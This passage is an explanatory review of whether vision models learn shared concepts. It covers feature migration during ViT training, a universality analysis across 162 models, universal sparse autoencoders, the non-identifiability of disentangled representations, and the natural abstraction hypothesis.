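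The prediction that models learn broad categories before fine ones is compatible with the finding by Favero and colleagues that diffusion models learn small-scale features before large ones. Favero and colleagues describe a hierarchy of parts within wholes, while Saxe and colleagues describe one of kinds within broader kinds. A model could learn lenses before whole cameras and still learn "camera" before "reflex camera".

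### Following features through training

Seeing when categories appear in a real vision transformer requires examining it repeatedly as it trains. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues did this in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (August 2026). They trained a small 12-layer transformer with labels for 300 passes through ImageNet, and another on Mixed 10, a version of ImageNet with only ten broad classes. At many points during training, they fitted a sparse autoencoder with 960 entries to the class token at every layer. They treated features from different times or layers as similar if the features ranked the test photographs in a similar order.

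A feature migrates if the layer where it is easiest to detect shifts by more than one layer. Most migration happened early in training and went towards earlier layers, by about 2.5 layers on average where it was strongest. Migration towards deeper layers never involved more than 4 percent of the features from any one layer at any one time. The deeper layers also settled sooner and more firmly than the shallow ones. A category feature may therefore first appear near the output, and earlier layers may later compute part of it.

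Järve and colleagues also sorted features by the ImageNet classes that activated them. They counted a feature as specific to one class if it responded less than half as strongly to any other class. A superclass feature had to respond with similar strength to 2 to 10 classes that share an immediate parent in WordNet, and much less to any others.

| Passes through the data | One class | Superclass | Other | Total |
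|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 | 825 |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 | 959 |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 | 1,308 |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 | 1,406 |

These numbers may not contradict the theory, even though 70 features for single classes existed before there was one for a superclass. The sorting rule excludes the broadest categories. A feature that separated animals from everything else would respond to hundreds of classes and count as "other", along with features for colours and textures. The table also starts after a full pass through more than a million photographs, by which time the network may already have learned the broadest distinctions. And this network was trained with labels, which rewarded it for separating 1,000 narrow classes.

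A fairer test would be to save the model many times during the first pass and measure how well each saved version separates devices from other things, cameras from other devices, and reflex cameras from other cameras. Järve and colleagues list self-supervised training among the cases they have not studied, and they trained each network only once.

Their comparison of the two datasets also suggests how much the dictionary affects such counts. In the deeper layers, features from the ImageNet model tended to respond to many classes, while those from the Mixed 10 model were more specific. Järve and colleagues think this may be because a dictionary with 960 entries is too small to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own feature but has more than enough entries for ten classes. If so, some features may look like broad categories only because the dictionary is too small.

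## Whether different models learn the same concepts

Järve and colleagues trained each of their networks once, and Fel and colleagues studied a single DINOv2 model. How far such findings carry over to other models depends on where concepts come from. If regularities in the visual world determine them, a researcher who has identified a camera feature in one model knows to look for it in others. If concepts depend on the architecture, the training task or the random starting weights, researchers have to examine each new model from scratch. Comparisons of many models show that they share some concepts, but it has been proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee this.

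### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 162 models. These include convolutional networks and transformers, trained with labels, with captions or with neither. The models are hard to compare directly because one may represent a photograph as a list of 768 numbers and another as a list of 2,048, and no number in the first list corresponds to a particular number in the second. The researchers therefore compared which photographs each model represents as similar.

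They used 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object, or 22,248 in all, and took each model's representation *z* from just before the output layer. They calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs as

*S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²)*

This is 1 if the two representations are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by *σ*. Every model now has a table of the same size, whatever the length of its representations. The next step, symmetric non-negative matrix factorisation, looks for a smaller table *W* that reproduces the large one:

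*minimise ½‖S − WWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in W*

*W* has one row for each photograph and 50 columns, which the researchers call dimensions. The entries are loadings, and the similarity of two photographs is roughly the sum of the products of their loadings on each dimension. Suppose one dimension stands for optical instruments and another for dark objects. A black camera has loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, a silver telescope 0.9 and 0.1, and a black cat 0 and 0.9. The camera's similarity to the telescope is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.78, and its similarity to the cat is 0.54. The telescope and the cat have a similarity of 0.09.

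To find out whether a dimension recurs, Mahner and colleagues paired each of a model's 50 dimensions with one dimension of another model, choosing the pairs that gave the best overall match. The score for a pair is the squared cosine between the two columns of loadings, which is 1 if they weight the photographs identically. Loadings are never negative, so even unrelated columns overlap a little. To correct for this, they shuffled the photographs 1,000 times, took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold *t*, and rescaled each score *s* to (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), with a minimum of 0. With a threshold of 0.10, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.33. A dimension's universality is its average rescaled score over the other 161 models.

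The most universal dimension scored 0.54. Repeating the factorisation for a single model from different starting points gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the best-shared dimensions recur only partly across models.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | trained models | 0.031 |
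| Random numbers | trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | untrained networks | 0.223 |

The first four rows show that what trained models share comes mostly from training. In the last row, however, untrained networks with random weights agreed with one another about as well as trained networks did. Running the same photographs through broadly similar architectures is enough to produce common structure, so agreement alone doesn't show that models have learned something about the world.

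### The dimensions that recur

Mahner and colleagues showed online workers the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on a dimension and asked whether the photographs shared a kind of object, an appearance, both or neither. The workers rated 1,059 dimensions chosen to represent the full set of 8,100. They saw nothing in common among the photographs for 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal ones. They saw a shared kind of object, with or without a shared appearance, for 80 percent of the most universal dimensions.

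A dimension for prepared food had a universality of 0.30 and one for mostly green plants had 0.29, while one for round things such as dials and wheels had 0.15. The labels are approximate, since the majority labels from two random halves of the workers matched only 57 percent of the time. But a measure that didn't use human raters gave the same result. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78 percent of the variation in loadings was between kinds of object, whereas in the least universal tenth, about 71 percent was between photographs of the same kind of object.

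The choice of layer and photographs favours this result, because categories are easiest to read in a network's last layers and the collection consists of pictures of single objects sorted by kind. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths and found that the more universal dimensions were again easier to interpret. At the earliest depth, however, workers labelled only 3 percent of dimensions as purely about a kind of object, and average universality was higher (0.377) than near the output (0.196). The scores at different depths use different reference sets, but they suggest that models agree at least as much about simple visual properties as about objects.

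Universal dimensions also contribute no more to a model's representation than other dimensions. When the researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the similarity table became, the loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01). Universal dimensions are unusually easy to interpret, but studying only those would miss much of how the model distinguishes photographs.

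### Brains and human judgements

If models learn the same concepts because of how the world is structured, animals that see the same world might learn them too. Mahner and colleagues tested this with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that responds to objects. Across models, the universality of a model's dimensions correlated at 0.74 with how well it predicted the recordings, and at 0.76 with how well it predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out.

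Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices with 42 percent accuracy and the less universal half with 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The difference is real but small. The correlations across models are much more striking, but they may be partly due to the 25 networks in the set that were trained on narrow tasks and had low universality. Controlling for object categories left the correlation with the macaque recordings unchanged and lowered the correlation with human choices to 0.58.

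Untrained networks again serve as a control. When universality was measured only among untrained networks, it was almost uncorrelated with how well they predicted the macaque recordings (0.06) but still correlated with how well they predicted human choices (0.67). The architecture and the photographs could therefore partly explain the link with behaviour, but the link with the brain recordings seems to require training.

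### Models trained without labels

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. They found no reliable effect of architecture, model size or ImageNet accuracy. The finding on model size seems to conflict with the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models grow more alike as they get larger, but the two studies measured agreement differently.

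They didn't directly compare models trained with and without labels. The closest test used nine transformers trained on the same 15 million images. Some learned by view matching, some from captions and some from both. Those that learned only from captions had the lowest universality, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among ten networks trained without labels, those that learned by methods such as view matching scored higher than those that solved puzzles or guessed how far a picture had been rotated. The estimated effect was large, but the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.065). With nine or ten models, such tests can miss substantial effects, so they don't show that the training method is irrelevant.

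In the larger controlled comparison, by contrast, the training task had a clear effect. The 25 networks, each trained on a narrow task, had the same architecture and training images. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise, a task that needs no labels, had the least universal. Training images matter as well. A label-free network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half as much as similar networks trained on varied objects. Because most of the 162 models were trained with labels, a label-free model's score mainly measures its agreement with models trained with labels.

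### One dictionary for three models

Fifty dimensions are too few to have a feature for every part or object. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for finer concepts by training one dictionary of 6,144 entries on three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained with captions), and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet's labels.

Each model has its own encoder and its own decoder, but the list of activations between them is common to all three. At each training step, the algorithm picks one model *i* at random, encodes its patch tokens *A⁽ⁱ⁾*, and uses the resulting activations to rebuild the tokens of every model *j* for the same photographs. Training reduces the total error

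*Σ_j ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Ψ⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾) D⁽ʲ⁾‖*

where *Ψ⁽ⁱ⁾* is the encoder of the chosen model and *D⁽ʲ⁾* is the dictionary of model *j*. If entry 17 were active on lenses in DINOv2 but stood for fur in SigLIP's dictionary, a photograph of a camera would produce a large error. The training therefore pushes each entry towards the same meaning in all three models.

Thasarathan and colleagues could partly rebuild the other models' tokens from any one model's activations, so the models share some information. They then counted how often each entry was active in each model and calculated the entropy of those counts, scaled so that equal use by all three models gives 1. An entry used equally by two models and never by the third would score ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63. The scores peaked at 1 and near 0.6, and few entries belonged to a single model. The shared entries included colours, curves, bolts and dog faces.

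Models can activate an entry equally often but in different places. For roughly the 100 most important entries, 50 to 80 percent of activations coincided in all three models, but the share fell for less important ones. On average, 27 percent of DINOv2's activations coincided with those of both other models, compared with 33 percent for ViT and 34 percent for SigLIP. DINOv2 therefore more often activates an entry when at least one of the others doesn't. The researchers take this as a sign that SigLIP and ViT have more in common with each other, but the measure can't show that directly, because it counts only activations that coincide in all three models.

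Entries that were often active in all three models at once also tended to contribute more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 over the whole dictionary. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal, whereas Mahner and colleagues found almost no such relation. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. An entry's importance depends on its average activation, and being active more often can raise both that average and the overlap between models. The shared training also favors entries that help reconstruct the activations of all three models.

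Some entries were active only in DINOv2. They responded to lines converging in the distance, to tilted scenes, and to the corners and top faces of boxes. Fel and colleagues also found perspective features in DINOv2. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that matching different views of one photograph encourages such features. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their training images. A model trained without labels can therefore have concepts that a researcher who knew only the other two models would not think to look for.

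Sharing a dictionary entry also does not guarantee that models share a concept. When the researchers generated the image that most activated an entry for brown grass in each model, some models' images included birds. The dictionary can link two features only because they tend to occur together, such as a feature for cameras in one model and a feature for camera straps in another.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with one trained separately for each model. Only 38 percent of entries for ViT, 26 percent for DINOv2 and 23 percent for SigLIP had a reasonably similar counterpart. The researchers infer that joint training reveals concepts that separate training misses. But two dictionaries trained in the same way on one model can also differ considerably, and the study used random directions as its baseline, not a second dictionary trained the same way. It is therefore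 unclear how much of the mismatch comes from joint training.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) asked whether unlabelled data could guarantee that different models learn the same concepts. They studied disentangled representations, in which each number follows one underlying factor, such as an object's size or the brightness of the light. They proved that no method can find such a representation for arbitrary data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

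Two factors are enough to see why. Suppose that every photograph in a collection shows a camera and that only its size, *z₁*, and the brightness, *z₂*, vary. Both are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

*p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)*

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many photographs would be a round cloud. Turning a round cloud by 45 degrees doesn't change its shape. The turned axes are

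*u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2*

These also have a variance of 1 and are independent of each other. Someone could describe the same collection by treating *u₁* and *u₂* as the true factors, with size equal to (*u₁* + *u₂*)/√2 and brightness equal to (*u₁* − *u₂*)/√2. Increasing *u₁* alone would then make the camera both larger and brighter. Both descriptions produce the same photographs equally often, so a model trained only on photographs can't determine which is right, however many there are.

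The full theorem also covers independent factors with other distributions. The proof stretches each factor until it follows a Gaussian distribution, rotates the factors, and then reverses the stretching. The new factors have the original distribution, but each one depends on all the old ones. Because there are infinitely many rotations, there are infinitely many such sets of factors.

Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods meant to produce disentangled representations. All were variants of an autoencoder that compresses a picture into ten numbers and is trained to make them independent. With six settings for each method, 50 random starts and seven sets of pictures with known factors, they trained more than 12,000 models. The random start and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.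 *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later paper, adds that models that score well on one measure of disentanglement don't always score well on another.

In the example, a linear probe could recover the camera's size from *u₁* and *u₂* just as well as from *z₁* and *z₂*, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model loses information. But the data don't determine whether any single unit or feature represents size. This matters for interpreting a model, since the aim is usually to find the feature that represents "camera".

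### Where the missing assumptions come from

Models nevertheless agree more than the theorem requires, so something must supply the assumptions. Some come from the researchers' tools. Without the rule against negative loadings, Mahner and colleagues could have rotated *W* in any way without changing *WWᵀ*. Turning the two dimensions in the earlier example by 45 degrees would give the black cat a loading of −0.64 on one of them, which the rule forbids. A sparsity penalty like the one Olshausen and Field used has a similar effect, because a rotation that mixes the patterns raises the penalty. Locatello and colleagues note that such methods can provably recover the underlying factors when the data are a plain weighted sum of independent, non-Gaussian factors.

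The training task can remove this ambiguity. Suppose that a view-matching method makes two versions of each photograph that share the kind of object, *z₁*, but have their brightness, *z₂*, reset at random. For an axis at an angle *θ* to *z₁*, the correlation between its values in the two versions is cos² *θ*, which is 1 for the kind of object, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0 for brightness. A model trained to find the axis on which the versions agree most will therefore learn the kind of object. This result depends on a person's decision to vary the brightness and keep the object the same.

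This only separates what the versions share from what they don't. If they share both the kind of object, such as a camera, and the setting, such as a tabletop, every mixture of the two has a correlation of 1, so the model could still represent them in any combination. The linear version of Barlow Twins that Simon and colleagues analysed in 2023 has the same ambiguity, since rotating its outputs leaves the training objective unchanged. Training determines which patterns the model represents, but not which output represents each one. Korchinski and colleagues describe a more complete recovery, but it depends on the stronger assumption that a hidden tree generates the data.

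Most models that researchers compare share many such assumptions. They divide pictures into local regions and learn from photographs that people took, often from ImageNet, and those that use view matching apply similar crops and colour changes. Agreement between them could therefore reflect common habits in machine learning as well as the structure of the world. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are mostly built for tasks people find useful and that their pictures show everyday objects. A stronger test would compare models that differ in all these respects, for example one trained on street video by grouping pixels that move together and one trained on still photographs by view matching.

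### The natural abstraction hypothesis

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis proposes that many different learners, including people and neural networks, will converge on the same abstractions. He defines an abstraction as a summary of something that keeps whatever is relevant to predicting other things far away from it and discards the rest.

A learner with limited capacity does best to keep hidden variables that help predict many other things in a photograph and drop details that don't. For example, it should keep the variable "camera" but drop the exact position of every scratch on the camera's body, which reveals almost nothing about the rest of the photograph. People have to predict the same world with limited brains, so they should end up with the same variables and might name them. An unsupervised learner would then find many of the categories that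 people use, without anyone pointing them out.

Wentworth expects enough data to outweigh most differences in learners' initial assumptions. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues describes a case in which no amount of data can do this. The two claims are compatible if the hypothesis concerns only the information a learner keeps. A model that stores *u₁* and *u₂* has the same information about the camera's size and brightness as one that stores *z₁* and *z₂*. But the hypothesis would then be less useful for interpreting a model, because two learners could keep the same information and still divide it into different features.

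Abstractions also depend on what a learner has seen. People who have never encountered snow are unlikely to have a concept of it, and the network trained only on faces had little in common with other models. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that people who move somewhere snowy soon recognise snow as a kind of thing, so experience determines which abstractions someone learns but not which ones are available to learn. This is weaker than claiming that all learners arrive at one correct set. The results from the 162 models fit the weaker claim better, since the most universal dimension scored only 0.54 and every model also relied on dimensions that few others had.

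The hypothesis has attracted attention in AI alignment because human values might be a natural abstraction. If they were, a system trained only to predict the world would already represent them, and developers might need only a little further training to direct the system towards them. Vision models provide little evidence for this, because a camera looks broadly the same everywhere and is directly visible in a photograph, whereas people's values vary between cultures and are not directly visible. Wentworth is fairly confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions but less certain about the values themselves. Even if a model represented human values, it would not necessarily use them.
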